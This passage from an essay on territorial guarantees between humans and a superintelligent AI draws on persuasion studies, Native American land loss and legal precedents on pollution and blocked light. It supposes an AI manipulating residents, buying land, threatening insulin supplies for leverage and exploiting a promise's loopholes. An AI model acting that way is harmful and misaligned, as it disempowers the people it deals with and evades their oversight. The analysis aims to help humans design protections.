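Another possible test is whether the influence bypasses people's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that a person can examine, from manipulation, which deliberately gets around their ability to reason. The study argues that manipulation wrongs people even if it fails, because it doesn't respect their right to decide for themselves. The EU's AI Act is narrower and bans manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to.

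Applying the DeepMind distinction to a border would let in medicine and honest advice and keep out tricks, but inspectors would have to recognise the tricks. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and found that how often the model used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict whether it changed anyone's mind. Inspectors who counted tactics could therefore clear the conversations that influenced people most. An AI could also give people only real reasons, all from one side, which would leave their reasoning intact but give them a skewed sample to reason from.

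The last candidate is whether people would still endorse the result if they learned how the AI had produced it. Salvi and colleagues ran roughly this test. Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and about a third kept it. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. Among participants the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points. That works out to around six in seven keepers standing by a choice that the chatbot may have made for them.

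Perhaps they liked the books. The stakes were low, and a sponsored novel may be as good as any other. But people also tend to defend choices they have already made, and the test can't separate the two explanations. This problem gets worse over longer periods, because an influence that changes what people value also changes how they judge it. People who grew up on the AI's stories might happily endorse them. A fair judgment would have to come from people the AI hadn't reached.

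The line about reasoning seems closest to what people object to, but to apply it, they would have to judge the motives and omissions of a mind much cleverer than their own. It may be easier to limit how much the AI can say and through which channels.

### Sealing the reserve off

The residents could try to keep all messages out by cutting the cables, banning outside receivers and jamming the radio. The Soviet Union jammed foreign stations for most of the period from 1948 to 1988, and many people listened anyway, especially outside the big cities. A superintelligent AI could also signal with light from satellites. Some of the Iridium communications satellites, launched from 1997, accidentally reflected flashes of sunlight brighter than Venus. An AI could flash messages on purpose, and the residents could block them only by stopping people from looking at the sky.

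Blocking all messages from outside would harm a regional reserve more than one that covered the whole Earth. If all humans are inside, they lose only what the AI would have sent. If some live elsewhere, residents also lose contact with relatives, access to other people's science and human reports of what the AI is doing outside. In both cases, someone inside has to run the jammers and decide what counts as forbidden. That gives a few people great power over everyone else, and means the AI would have only those few to win over if a message did get through.

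### Narrow channels that everyone can inspect

Japan's rulers tried something in between. From 1641 to the 1850s, almost the only Europeans they let in were Dutch traders, who lived on Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, and had to write regular reports on world news for the government. Useful things arrived slowly this way. A working smallpox vaccine reached Nagasaki in 1849, half a century after Edward Jenner published his method, partly because earlier samples had spoiled on the voyage. In 1852, the Dutch warned that American warships were coming, but officials made little use of the warning and most of the country never heard it.

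A reserve could make its channel public. The AI might send one short written bulletin a day that anyone could read and answer. It couldn't tell different people different things, and critics would have time to reply. The experiments give some support to each part of this design. A single written message shifted people's views about a third less than a conversation did (arithmetic from the figures Simon reports). Limiting the AI's messages to human length and speed removed its advantage over the coached debaters. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections undid the effect of the AI's false claims.

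The limits would have to cover everything the AI sends, because an AI limited to 50 words a message could still hold a million conversations at once. Even at human speed, an AI persuaded people about as well as some of the best debaters in the world, and a superintelligent AI might choose its 50 words much better. Inspection works only if the inspectors have knowledge that didn't come from the AI. To spot what a bulletin leaves out, the reserve would need its own scientists, libraries and telescopes, which it might neglect if the AI's answers were always better. Residents would also have to test any recipe for a medicine themselves, since a text that looks harmless can describe a harmful drug.

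Because the effect of a single conversation fades, the residents could also require two votes, a year apart, before anyone could admit the AI or give up land, and allow no messages about the question in between. In the follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, about 85% of the AI's effect was gone after about ten months (arithmetic). The remaining 1.9 points could still decide a close vote, so the residents might also want to require a large majority.

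## Can trade and lawful purchase take the territory away?

People who would never vote to open the border might still sell the AI a farm. If enough of them did, the reserve would gradually pass out of human control through voluntary sales.

### Why trade can help the weaker side

One reason to welcome trade with a much stronger partner is comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The economist David Ricardo set out the principle in 1817. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

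| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. They swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country ends up with 30 buns and 30 hot dogs, and each has worked less.

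Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but it could bake 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could bake only 1.5. Both countries gain from trading at any price between those two figures, and here they trade at two buns per hot dog. This trade would still save Sylvania five hours if Freedonia were a million times faster at everything, so the principle of comparative advantage can sound reassuring about a superintelligent AI.

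### Why it doesn't guarantee a living

Comparative advantage only compares Sylvania with trade to Sylvania without it. If Sylvanians couldn't feed themselves without trade, they might gain from it and still starve. The example also assumes that they keep their land and ovens and, as Yudkowsky points out, that their labour continues to exist.

Horses show how that can fail. A horse could pull a cart as well in 1960 as in 1910, but once people had trucks and tractors, its work was seldom worth the cost of its hay. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1918 and about 3 million by 1960.

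If AIs can buy or rent land in a reserve, humans could lose the use of it through lawful trade. Suppose a field feeds 10 people when a human farms it, but an AI could use it to make goods worth enough grain to feed 1,000. The AI can outbid any farmer for the field, so a farmer who rents it will lose it, however good they are at farming.

Economists often reply that people, unlike horses, own property. Their land, houses and shares may become more valuable as machines get more productive. The farmer who owns the field could rent it to the AI and use the income to buy grain for hundreds of people. Even *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which is pessimistic about the long run, accepts that people might benefit from growth through capital they own, or through government payments, after their labour had lost nearly all its value. But neighbours who own nothing would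 depend on those payments.

The reply is weaker if owners can sell. Suppose the machine economy doubles every year and the price of land rises with it. A family that sells its farm for $1 million gives up land that will be worth about $1 billion after ten years of doubling. If the family put the money into the AI's companies, its wealth might keep up with the price of land. If it left the money in a bank, it could buy back about a thousandth of the farm after those ten years. Even a family that invested well would have swapped land inside the reserve for a claim on companies outside it, and that claim has value only while the AI honours it.

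Each sale also affects people who didn't sell. If the AI buys 600 of a valley's 1,000 farms, the school, the clinic and the grain merchant lose most of their customers. The other 400 farmers then have more reason to sell, although all 1,000 might have preferred that nobody sold.

The AI wouldn't have to enter the land it bought. It could leave a field empty or rent it to a human on terms it chose, and if the tenant fell behind on the rent, the reserve's own police would evict them.

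### What happened to Native American land

Yudkowsky mentions Native Americans as people whose labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. Their history is also the best evidence of what happens to a reserve when outsiders can buy it.

Governments recognised the danger early. In the Royal Proclamation of 1763, quoted in Central Michigan University's *A Brief History of Land Transfers*, the British Crown admitted that buyers of Native land had committed "Great Frauds and Abuses" and reserved future purchases to itself. In 1790, the US Congress adopted a similar rule, voiding any sale of Native land not made at a public treaty under federal authority. This protected tribes from private swindlers, but it left them with one lawful buyer, a government that could also take their land by force.

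In 1887, Congress passed the General Allotment Act, or Dawes Act. Reformers believed that private property would turn Native people into farmers, and settlers wanted the land. The government divided reservations into plots, often 160 acres for a family, and held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could use the land but not sell it. The government could buy the "surplus" land and sell it to settlers.

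Native land shrank from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. Butler and Gutmann's *Land under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Indian Affairs* gives 136.4 million acres for 1887, and Wilson's *Indian Land Problems* gives 52.1 million for the mid-1930s. By either pair of figures, between 60% and 65% of the land was gone.

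Most of the lost land went through the government. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation puts surplus land at 60 million acres, about two thirds of the loss. FEMA's page *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)* adds that the government paid tribes for some of this land and simply opened the rest to settlers. The loss was also quick. In Butler and Gutmann's figures, Native land fell by 32 million acres between 1887 and 1890, long before the 25-year trusts on the new plots could run out.

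Even when the government asked for consent, it sometimes got it by fraud. Palmer (2011), in *Sold! The Loss of Kiowa Allotments in the Post–Indian Reorganization Era*, describes how federal commissioners fraudulently collected signatures from 456 of the 562 eligible men on the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache reservation in 1892. Most Kiowas opposed the deal. The government gave tribal members about 18% of the reservation as plots and paid roughly $2 million for most of the rest, which works out to about $1.30 an acre. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued because an earlier treaty required three quarters of the men to agree to any sale. In 1903, the Supreme Court declined to look into the fraud and held that Congress could override the treaty.

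Native people lost the other 27 million acres after Congress relaxed the rules on the plots they had kept. A 1902 law let heirs sell inherited land. The Burke Act of 1906 let officials end the trust early for any owner they judged "competent". Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how much of this land was lost to sale, fraud or tax debt, and many families lost theirs through some mixture of the three.

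Owners could lose land through tax debt even when no buyer cheated them. An official who ended a trust gave the owner a fee patent, a title that made the land both saleable and taxable. According to *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing* (McMillen, 2025), the government issued more than 32,000 fee patents between 1906 and 1920, covering 4.2 million acres. It issued about 10,000 of these patents without the owners' consent. Owners with little cash mortgaged their land to pay the tax, and those who fell behind on the mortgage sold the land or lost it to the lender. If owners didn't pay the tax, the county auctioned the land. A Kiowa woman named Tsomah said in 1928 that she had never wanted her patent and had to sell to pay her taxes and debts.

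Fraud was also common. McMillen describes a superintendent and a clerk who worked with a land dealer to get two dozen Otoe people to apply for patents, and charged them for the paperwork. A report by the Commissioner of Indian Affairs describes buyers who obtained deeds to about 75 plots in Oklahoma, some without the owners' signatures, after Congress lifted restrictions there in 1906.

But many owners sold without being tricked or taxed into it. In 1907 and 1908, officials approved nearly everyone who applied for a patent, and by 1908 they found that 60% of patent holders had lost their land. In the part of Oklahoma that Palmer studied, Kiowa owners lost 59% of their land between 1901 and 1995. More than half of that loss came after 1934, when Congress ended allotment and officials again had to approve sales.

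Palmer read 97 of their applications. In 39, the owners said they wanted money for living expenses or home improvements, and in 21 they said they wanted to buy a home. The owners may have given the reasons they thought officials would accept, but these are ordinary reasons to sell. Sales largely stopped in the early 1970s, after the Kiowa adopted a constitution and the tribe began buying plots itself.

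About two thirds of the national loss came from a government that could rewrite its own promises, which an AI that kept a territorial guarantee wouldn't do. The Kiowa sales after 1934 are closer to what an honest AI might cause, and through them Kiowa owners still lost about a third of the land they had held in 1901 in Palmer's study area (arithmetic). Most of the buyers were other farmers with limited money, while an AI could offer everyone a house and a lifetime income on the same day.

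### Supplies that can stop

Even if nobody sold any land, the reserve could come to depend on what it bought, because the more people gain from a trade, the less reason they have to keep making the goods themselves. In the hot-dog example, Sylvania gives up baking. If Freedonia then stopped delivering buns, Sylvania would have 45 hot dogs and no buns, and after a generation without baking, nobody there would know how to make buns.

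An AI could stop selling insulin to the reserve without breaking its promise to stay out. Threatening to stop might be enough to gain territory. The AI could offer to continue deliveries if the reserve gave up a valley, and the government would have little time to find another source because people with type 1 diabetes can die within days or weeks without insulin.

Palmer records a small case of this in Oklahoma, where white farmers who owned threshing machines often refused to thresh Kiowa farmers' wheat. They could leave a Kiowa farmer unable to use a good crop he had grown on his own land, without going near his farm.

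Having other suppliers helps a great deal. Russia supplied about 40% of the European Union's imported gas in 2021 and cut off most of its pipeline deliveries in 2022. Prices soared, but Europe bought gas from Norway, the United States and Qatar instead. A regional reserve might be able to buy from other human regions. If the reserve covered the whole Earth, the AI would be its only outside supplier.

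Supplies could also stop without any threat. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that as people's share of all spending shrinks, producers might stop making resource-intensive goods for them because other work pays better. An AI might close the insulin factory because it had few customers.

### Do institutions serve people they don't need?

Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument, which doesn't depend on any AI wanting power. They think economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because neither could function without people. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies need staff and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so even a harsh government has reasons to keep most people alive and working.

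If AI did the work, people would still have votes and some money, but companies and states would have less reason to care what they wanted. A state that taxed AI profits could ignore its citizens more safely. Companies that had replaced their workers could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make them richer still. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable but lose control over where the economy is going. In the worse one, AIs outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to get basic necessities.

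A reserve that kept AIs out would be partly protected, because it would still need human farmers, nurses and police. It could lose that protection if its government depended on the AI's money. Leaders who leased a third of the land to the AI and ran the state on the rent would need little from the residents. Some oil-rich governments already treat their people as if they need little from them. Norway also has a great deal of oil and doesn't do this, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still raises most of its budget from ordinary taxes.

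Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating technology as if it developed by itself and society could only adapt. He argues that in their account every feedback makes the problem worse and hardly anyone resists. He expects people to organise, fight back and sometimes reverse the trend. The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that people who tried to defend one institution would face pressure from the others. But they say much less about what happens when people do resist.

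The history of allotment partly supports Jedlička. From 1916, three Coeur d'Alene landowners, Philip Wildshoe, Morris Antelope and Anasta Smo, refused their forced patents and wouldn't pay the taxes. A federal appeals court decided in 1923 that the government had needed their consent. However, McMillen explains that officials then treated people who had accepted a patent and sold or mortgaged the land as having consented, so most of those who had lost land got little help. A critical official report followed in 1928, and Congress ended allotment in 1934. Resistance changed the policy, but most of the land had already been lost, and most of it was never returned.

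### What could keep the land in human hands?

The simplest remedy is to make the land impossible to sell, as in Tegmark's human-only zones. The ban would have to cover long leases, since Britain governed Hong Kong's New Territories for 99 years under one, and mortgages, because a lender who can seize a farm can end up owning it. It should also stop humans from buying land on the AI's behalf.

A ban on selling land can limit how its owners use it, as happened on Native American plots that stayed in trust. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) compared these plots with neighbouring ones that owners could sell, using satellite images from 1974 to 2012. A University of Wisconsin–Madison summary of later results (2023) reports that the plots owners could sell had 35% more land in cultivation and were 13% more likely to have buildings. Owners of trust land couldn't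 use it as security for a loan, and farmers couldn't easily combine small plots into larger farms.

Dippel and colleagues estimated that the right to sell would add between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre. The images show how people used the land, but not who profited. Many of the saleable plots had passed to buyers outside the tribe, so some of the extra farming was probably theirs.

Plots that can't be sold also accumulate owners. If each owner leaves their share to three children, a plot that starts with one owner has 243 after five generations. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2019), in *The Costs of 'Tenancy in Common'*, note that heirs to trust land must agree almost unanimously before anyone can sell it or change its use. A reserve could avoid this by letting residents sell to each other. Mexico's 1992 land reform at first let farmers sell only within their own community (University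 of Wisconsin–Madison). But a resident who sold this way would give up the difference between what a neighbour could pay and what the AI would have paid, which might be enormous.

The community could also own the land together and require a large majority to approve any sale. The AI would then have to persuade most of the residents instead of buying from one family at a time. In the 2020 study, people used tribally owned land more than private plots that could not be sold, but less than plots with full titles. But the community could stop a family from selling to pay for medical treatment abroad. Collective consent also depends on an honest count of the votes, as the 1892 signatures show.

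None of these rules protects a reserve from the threat of losing its supplies. To guard against that threat, it would have to keep making some of its own food, power and medicine. If Sylvania baked all its own buns, it would work 50 hours instead of the 45 it could work by trading for them. If it baked half, it would keep some of its bakers and work 47.5 hours.

Banning imports could do far more harm if the trading partner were a superintelligent AI. The reserve might not be able to make some medicines at any price, and a ban would then kill the people who needed them. It would make more sense to import the medicines and keep a stockpile. Switzerland makes importers hold several months' supply of staple foods, fuel and important drugs, which raises prices slightly. A stockpile doesn't end the dependence, but it gives people time to negotiate or find a substitute.

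An AI that couldn't buy land could still pay people to leave it. Some of the Kiowa who sold their land were moving to towns and cities for work. If the AI offered every young person in the reserve a better life elsewhere, the land might stay in human ownership with almost nobody living on it. The reserve could give people reasons to stay, but it could be certain of keeping them only by forbidding them to leave, which would restrict their freedom more than any of the other rules.

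## How have laws and nature reserves dealt with harm that starts outside?

Neighbours can harm each other without crossing a boundary, for example by making smoke or damming a stream. Courts have dealt with such cases for centuries, and some of their rules would suit a territorial guarantee better than others.

### Trespass and nuisance

The common law, which English judges developed and many former British colonies still use, treats entry and interference as separate wrongs. *Trespass and Nuisance*, a chapter for law students, explains that trespass protects an owner's exclusive possession of land, while nuisance protects their use and enjoyment of it. For example, someone who walks across your field without permission commits trespass, while someone who runs a foul-smelling factory next door may commit nuisance.

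An owner can win an intentional trespass case without proving any harm, but in a nuisance case the owner has to show that the interference was serious enough. Like a promise to stay out, a trespass rule is attractive because a judge only needs to know whether someone came in.

Trespass and nuisance are harder to tell apart when the thing that comes in is tiny. In the 1950s, an aluminium plant in Oregon gave off about 360 kg of fluoride compounds a day, which settled on a nearby farm and poisoned the cattle. The company argued that fumes drifting onto land weren't a trespass. This affected the damages, because Oregon allowed six years to sue for trespass but only two for nuisance. In *Martin v. Reynolds Metals* (1959), Oregon's Supreme Court sided with the farmers, holding that a trespass can consist of invisible particles, or even energy that only a physicist could measure, entering the land.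 By that definition, waste heat drifting into a reserve could be an entry.

Other American courts were more cautious. According to *Trespass and Nuisance*, Washington's Supreme Court accepted the Oregon rule for particles from a copper smelter but required proof of substantial damage, so that people couldn't sue over every speck. California treats noise, smells and light as nuisance unless they do physical damage. In Michigan, even dust doesn't count as trespass, according to Casebriefs' *Adams v. Cleveland-Cliffs Iron Co*. The drawback of Washington's rule is that it makes trespass work much like nuisance, because an owner can no longer win just by proving that something came in.

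Nuisance can also cover cases where nothing harmful crosses the boundary. Tate Modern, a London art gallery, opened a viewing platform from which hundreds of thousands of visitors a year could look into neighbouring glass-walled flats. In the UK Supreme Court's *Fearn & others v Board of Trustees of the Tate Gallery* (2023), three of the five judges held that this constant viewing was a nuisance. They said a benefit to the public could affect the remedy but couldn't excuse the harm, and that the residents didn't have to put up curtains.

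The majority also said that an owner isn't liable for a common and ordinary use of land, judged by the character of the area. An AI could rely on that exception in a machine zone full of factories, where giving off heat would be ordinary.

### Blocked light

A shadow fits neither idea easily, because the harm comes from something that fails to arrive.

English law gives light some protection. *Rights to Light*, a 2014 report by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, explains that an owner usually gains a right to light after it has reached a window across a neighbour's land for 20 years. The neighbour then can't block it without permission. One old version of the rule requires use since 1189, which sunlight on the Earth would easily satisfy. But only buildings can have this right, so it wouldn't protect crops in a reserve's open fields.

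Owners can also trade the right for money. In 2010, an English court ordered a developer to demolish two floors of a new building that blocked a neighbour's light. The building still stands, and the Law Commission thought the order's main result was to give neighbours more bargaining power over developers. In July 2025, another court awarded two flat owners £500,000 and £350,000 for lost light instead of stopping the development, according to *Judgment handed down in Cooper v Ludgate House Limited* (2025) by Maitland Chambers, whose barristers represented the owners. Money is a fair substitute for daylight in a flat with lamps, but farmers in a dark reserve would have to spend it on food from outside, probably from the AI.

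American courts enforced the English rule at first, but every state that later considered it rejected it as unsuited to a developing country. In Miami Beach, the Fontainebleau Hotel began building a 14-storey addition 20 feet from its boundary with another hotel, the Eden Roc. On winter afternoons, the addition's shadow would cover the Eden Roc's pool and sunbathing areas. A trial judge stopped the work on the principle that nobody may use their property to injure another's.

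In *Fontainebleau Hotel Corp. v. Forty-Five Twenty-Five, Inc.* (1959), the Florida District Court of Appeal overturned his order. It said that the principle protects only legal rights, and that no American court had found a right to sunlight without a contract or statute. It also held that a useful building was lawful even if the owner had put it up partly out of spite, and that the city could change its zoning rules if the public disagreed. The Florida Supreme Court, in *Forty-Five Twenty-Five v. Fontainebleau Hotel Corporation* (1960), declined to review the decision and gave no reasons. On this reasoning, an AI could lawfully darken a reserve with a shade in space as long as the shade did something useful, such as generating power.

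A later case went the other way. Glenn Prah had built a house in Wisconsin with solar collectors on the roof when Richard Maretti bought the lot to the south and planned a house that would shade them. Prah asked him to move it several feet, but they couldn't agree. In *Prah v. Maretti* (1982), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that blocking sunlight could be a nuisance. The majority said older courts had treated light as a matter of comfort and had not wanted to slow building, but sunlight was now a source of energy and development was less urgent.

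The majority left it to a trial court to decide whether Prah should win, by weighing how much harm he would suffer against what it would cost Maretti to avoid it. Justice Callow, dissenting, argued that a nuisance must be an "invasion", which normally means some kind of entry, and that a house built within the rules invades nothing. He also thought that solar heating was an unusually sensitive use of land. That second objection would not apply to growing wheat, but the first would apply to a shade in space as much as to a house. Wisconsin legislators later settled the point for solar panels. Under the *Wisconsin Statutes*, any structure built nearby after a solar energy system is installed is a nuisance if it interferes with the system, with no need to weigh the two sides' interests.

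### Smoke across a national border

The best-known ruling on cross-border pollution concerns a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, about ten miles from the US border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and forests in Washington State. In 1931, a joint US–Canadian commission put the damage at $350,000. Canada agreed to pay, but the fumes continued, and in 1935 the two governments sent the dispute to three arbitrators.

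There was little international law on air pollution. *Trail Smelter Arbitration* (1941) reproduces the governments' agreement, which required the arbitrators to apply American law on similar questions as well as international law. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, they awarded $78,000 in 1938 for damage since 1932. In 1941, they ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause injury by fumes in another state when the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is "clear and convincing".

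The United States had also claimed money for a violation of its sovereignty, which is close to claiming that the fumes had trespassed. The arbitrators did not decide whether its sovereignty had been violated, because the governments had asked them only about damage (United Nations, *Trail smelter case*, 1941).

Besides awarding money, the arbitrators required the smelter to keep instruments running near the border. If sulphur dioxide reached 0.3 parts per million for two 20-minute periods in a row during the growing season, and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its emissions until the reading fell. Farmers no longer had to wait for their crops to die and then sue. But this protection came more than a decade after they first complained, and it covered only one smelter.

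### What states owe each other

In 2001, the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who draft rules for the United Nations, finished a set of articles on preventing harm across borders. States have never turned them into a treaty, but courts and governments often use them as a guide. The articles cover lawful activities that risk causing "significant" harm in another state through their physical consequences.

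Under the commission's commentary, significant harm is more than detectable but doesn't have to be serious or substantial, which is a lower threshold than in the Trail case. The harm must be a real, objectively measurable detriment to something like health, farming or the environment. Both a small chance of disaster and a large chance of lesser harm count.

The meaning of "significant" is still open to argument. The Sun's output varies by about 0.1% over its 11-year cycle, so an AI that blocked 0.1% of the Earth's sunlight could say that the change was merely detectable. Blocking 1% would eventually cool the planet by nearly 2 K, which is surely significant, but the definition doesn't show where the line falls between the two.

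The articles require states to take all appropriate measures to prevent such harm or reduce the risk of it. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state must take proper care but doesn't have to guarantee the result. A state that took every reasonable precaution and still poisoned its neighbour's river would not have broken this duty. More dangerous activities require more care. States should also assess risky projects in advance, notify neighbours that might be harmed, and wait up to six months for their reply before approving the project.

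In July 2025, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, applied the same duty to greenhouse gases in a unanimous advisory opinion. The court said that states must use all the means they have to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that the standard of care is strict and depends partly on what a state is able to do. A state that breaches this duty may have to stop the breach and compensate those it harms.

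The court also held that each state can be responsible for its own contribution to damage that many states caused together. This answers the excuse that nobody's share is big enough to matter, which every company in Critch's story of a machine economy could truthfully offer. To get compensation, however, a country must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between another state's wrongful act and its own losses, which is difficult for a single flood or drought. The opinion is not binding, though courts will probably cite it.

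### Economic pressure

The 2001 articles don't cover harm from trade or persuasion, because they apply only to physical consequences. The commentary specifically excludes harm from a state's economic policies.

International law has a separate rule against intervention in another state's affairs. The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), in which the International Court of Justice found that the United States had acted unlawfully by arming and training the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court explained that intervention is wrongful when it coerces a state on matters the state has the right to decide freely, such as its political and economic system.

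The United States had also stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar imports from there by 90% and finally banned all trade. The court said it could not regard these measures as a breach of the rule against intervention. It gave hardly any reasons there, but elsewhere in the judgment it said a state doesn't have to keep trading with another for longer than it wants to, unless it has promised to. The two countries had signed a commercial treaty in 1956, and the court found that the trade ban broke it.

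Refusing to trade is lawful by default, even if the other side can't manage without the goods. An AI that stopped selling insulin to a reserve would be in the same legal position as the United States would have been without the 1956 treaty, so the people in the reserve would need a separate promise of supplies.

### A promise about salmon

The closest precedent for a promise that failed because of outside harm comes from the rivers of Washington State. In 1854 and 1855, Isaac Stevens, the governor of Washington Territory, negotiated treaties in which Native American tribes gave up most of their land. Nakamura, in *United States v. State of Washington*, explains that the tribes received permanent reservations and kept the right to fish at their usual places outside them. They signed largely because the United States promised to protect their salmon fishing for good. At one of the meetings,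 Stevens told them that the paper "secures your fish".

Salmon hatch in streams, grow up at sea and return to the streams to spawn. As Washington built roads, it ran many of these streams through culverts, or pipes under the road. Fish couldn't get through many of the culverts, which cut salmon off from about a thousand miles of stream. The state didn't stop tribal members from reaching their fishing places, but there were fewer fish to catch. A court had ruled in 1974 that the tribes were entitled to half of the salmon available for catching, but that didn't keep the total from falling.

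In 2001, 21 tribes and the US government asked a federal court to rule that the culverts violated the treaties. The court agreed in 2007, and in 2013 it ordered the state to fix them, as the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Washington* (2016) recounts. The state had to replace most of the worst ones by 2030. ELAW's *United States v. Washington* (2017) notes that the deadlines depended on ecological and economic factors, and that the state could leave less important culverts in place until they wore out or it rebuilt the road for other reasons.

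The tribes argued that a right to fish means nothing if the other side may destroy the fish. The state's lawyers claimed that Washington could block every salmon stream running into Puget Sound without breaking the treaties. The appeal judges did not believe that the tribes would have given up their land for a promise that allowed this. They relied partly on a 1908 Supreme Court ruling that a government that sets aside dry land for a tribe to farm also implicitly sets aside the water to irrigate it.

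Washington replied that the treaties gave the tribes access to fishing places and a share of the catch, and contained nothing about streams or roads. If the treaties implied a duty to protect fish, the state argued, that duty had no clear limit, because dams, farms and logging also harm salmon. The state also thought it unfair for the federal government to sue over culverts it had helped design and approve. Repairs would cost billions of dollars, and other people's barriers would still block some streams.

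The appeal judges held that federal officials couldn't give away the tribes' rights by approving a culvert. They also said that some human activities could reduce the number of salmon without breaking the treaties. That addressed the worry about dams and farms, but the tribes would have to prove each new case separately. The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the appeal in *United States v. Washington* (2017). Judge William Fletcher defended the decision, and Judge O'Scannlain criticised it in an opinion.

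In June 2018, the US Supreme Court split four to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy had withdrawn because he had taken part in an earlier stage of the dispute as an appeal judge, more than 30 years before. The tie left the lower court's decision in place, so the tribes won. Pease and White argue in an environmental law journal that the result correctly protected treaty rights. But the justices gave no reasons, and a tie sets no precedent for the rest of the country. With one more vote against them, the tribes would have lost, even though Washington had never denied that the promise existed or that its culverts blocked fish.

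### Nature reserves

Animals in nature reserves have no treaties with the people outside, and reserve managers seldom control the surrounding land. In *Averting Biodiversity Collapse in Tropical Forest Protected Areas* (2012), the ecologist William Laurance and many colleagues tried to measure how much that matters by interviewing 262 experienced researchers about 60 reserves in 36 tropical countries. They asked how 31 groups of plants and animals had fared over the previous 20 to 30 years, and how 21 possible causes of change, such as logging and fire, had developed inside and around the reserves.

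Each reserve's score combined the answers about the ten best-known groups. Around four fifths of the reserves had declined, and about half had declined seriously. The strongest predictors of decline were habitat damage, hunting, and the harvesting of wood and other forest products. Changes just outside a reserve mattered nearly as much as changes inside, and the two tended to be correlated. About 85% of the reserves had lost forest around their edges, while only 2% had gained any.

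Much of this harm involved entry. Hunters and loggers who cleared the land outside often came into the reserve as well, and a reserve that could keep them out would have done better. Weak government or a growing population could also have caused damage on both sides of the border. But farmers who clear the forest around a reserve harm it without entering, because the trees at its edge dry out and the animals inside can no longer reach other forests to find mates.

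The scores also rest on researchers' judgement. Beaudrot, Ahumada and colleagues (2016), in *Standardized Assessment of Biodiversity Trends in Tropical Forest Protected Areas*, used automatic cameras instead. According to Meadows (2016), in *Hope for Tropical Biodiversity After All*, they found that ground-dwelling mammals and birds were not declining overall. Their records covered only a few years and left out plants and most other animals, so the interview and camera results could both be right. The camera results give some reason to think that the interviews made reserves look worse than they are, but they don't test whether decline inside a reserve follows change outside it.

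### Which rules would work against an AI?

People drafting a territorial guarantee could copy some of these rules. The Trail arbitrators, for example, set a limit on a gas and made the smelter act on each reading. The duty to warn neighbours before starting something dangerous would also be useful.

Due diligence would be harder to apply to a superintelligent AI. To decide whether a state took proper care, judges compare its conduct with what a careful government would have done, but perhaps only another superintelligent AI could say what a careful one would have done. The duty of care grows with ability, so the AI would face a very high standard, but it would also be much better than its judges at explaining why it had met that standard. Proof would be difficult for a similar reason. In the Trail case, scientists from both countries could inspect the damaged forests and argue as equals,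 whereas human scientists would not be the AI's equals.

The bigger difference is enforcement. The aluminium company in Oregon had to obey the state's courts. Washington State had to obey federal courts, and the federal government took the tribes' side. Canada and the United States both had reasons to want a rule that worked, since smoke from Detroit drifted into Ontario. The ozone layer began to recover partly because the countries that made CFCs needed it too. A superintelligent AI might be stronger than any human court and unharmed by smoke from the reserve. If the reserve covered the whole Earth, there would be no humans outside it to take its side.

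The tribes won even though they were much weaker than the State of Washington, so the two sides don't have to be equal. Their advantage was that the state needed the federal courts for many other purposes and couldn't ignore one ruling without undermining the rest. An AI might be in a similar position if it and other AIs of about the same power settled their disputes in courts where humans could also sue. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs legal rights would be a step toward this arrangement. However, the AIs could set up courts that excluded humans, and it isn't obvious what they would gain by letting humans sue.

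Nicaragua won its case against the United States at the ICJ but had no way to enforce the judgment. The United States withdrew from the proceedings after the court decided in 1984 that it could hear the case. It rejected the 1986 judgment and vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, under a new government that was friendlier to the United States, and never received the compensation the court had said it was owed.

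## What would a promise have to say to cover harm without entry?

Nobody can enforce a promise, or keep it in good faith, without knowing what it forbids. "I will stay out" forbids only entry. A guarantee that also covers harm without entry could be worded in at least six ways, but each would leave an AI some way to comply with the wording and still ruin the reserve.

### No effect of any kind

The strictest version would be "nothing I do will affect the reserve". It would cover shade, smoke, propaganda and harms nobody has thought of yet, but no AI could keep it. Even a one-watt lamp on the Moon, shining evenly in all directions, would send about 200 trillion photons to the Earth every second (arithmetic).

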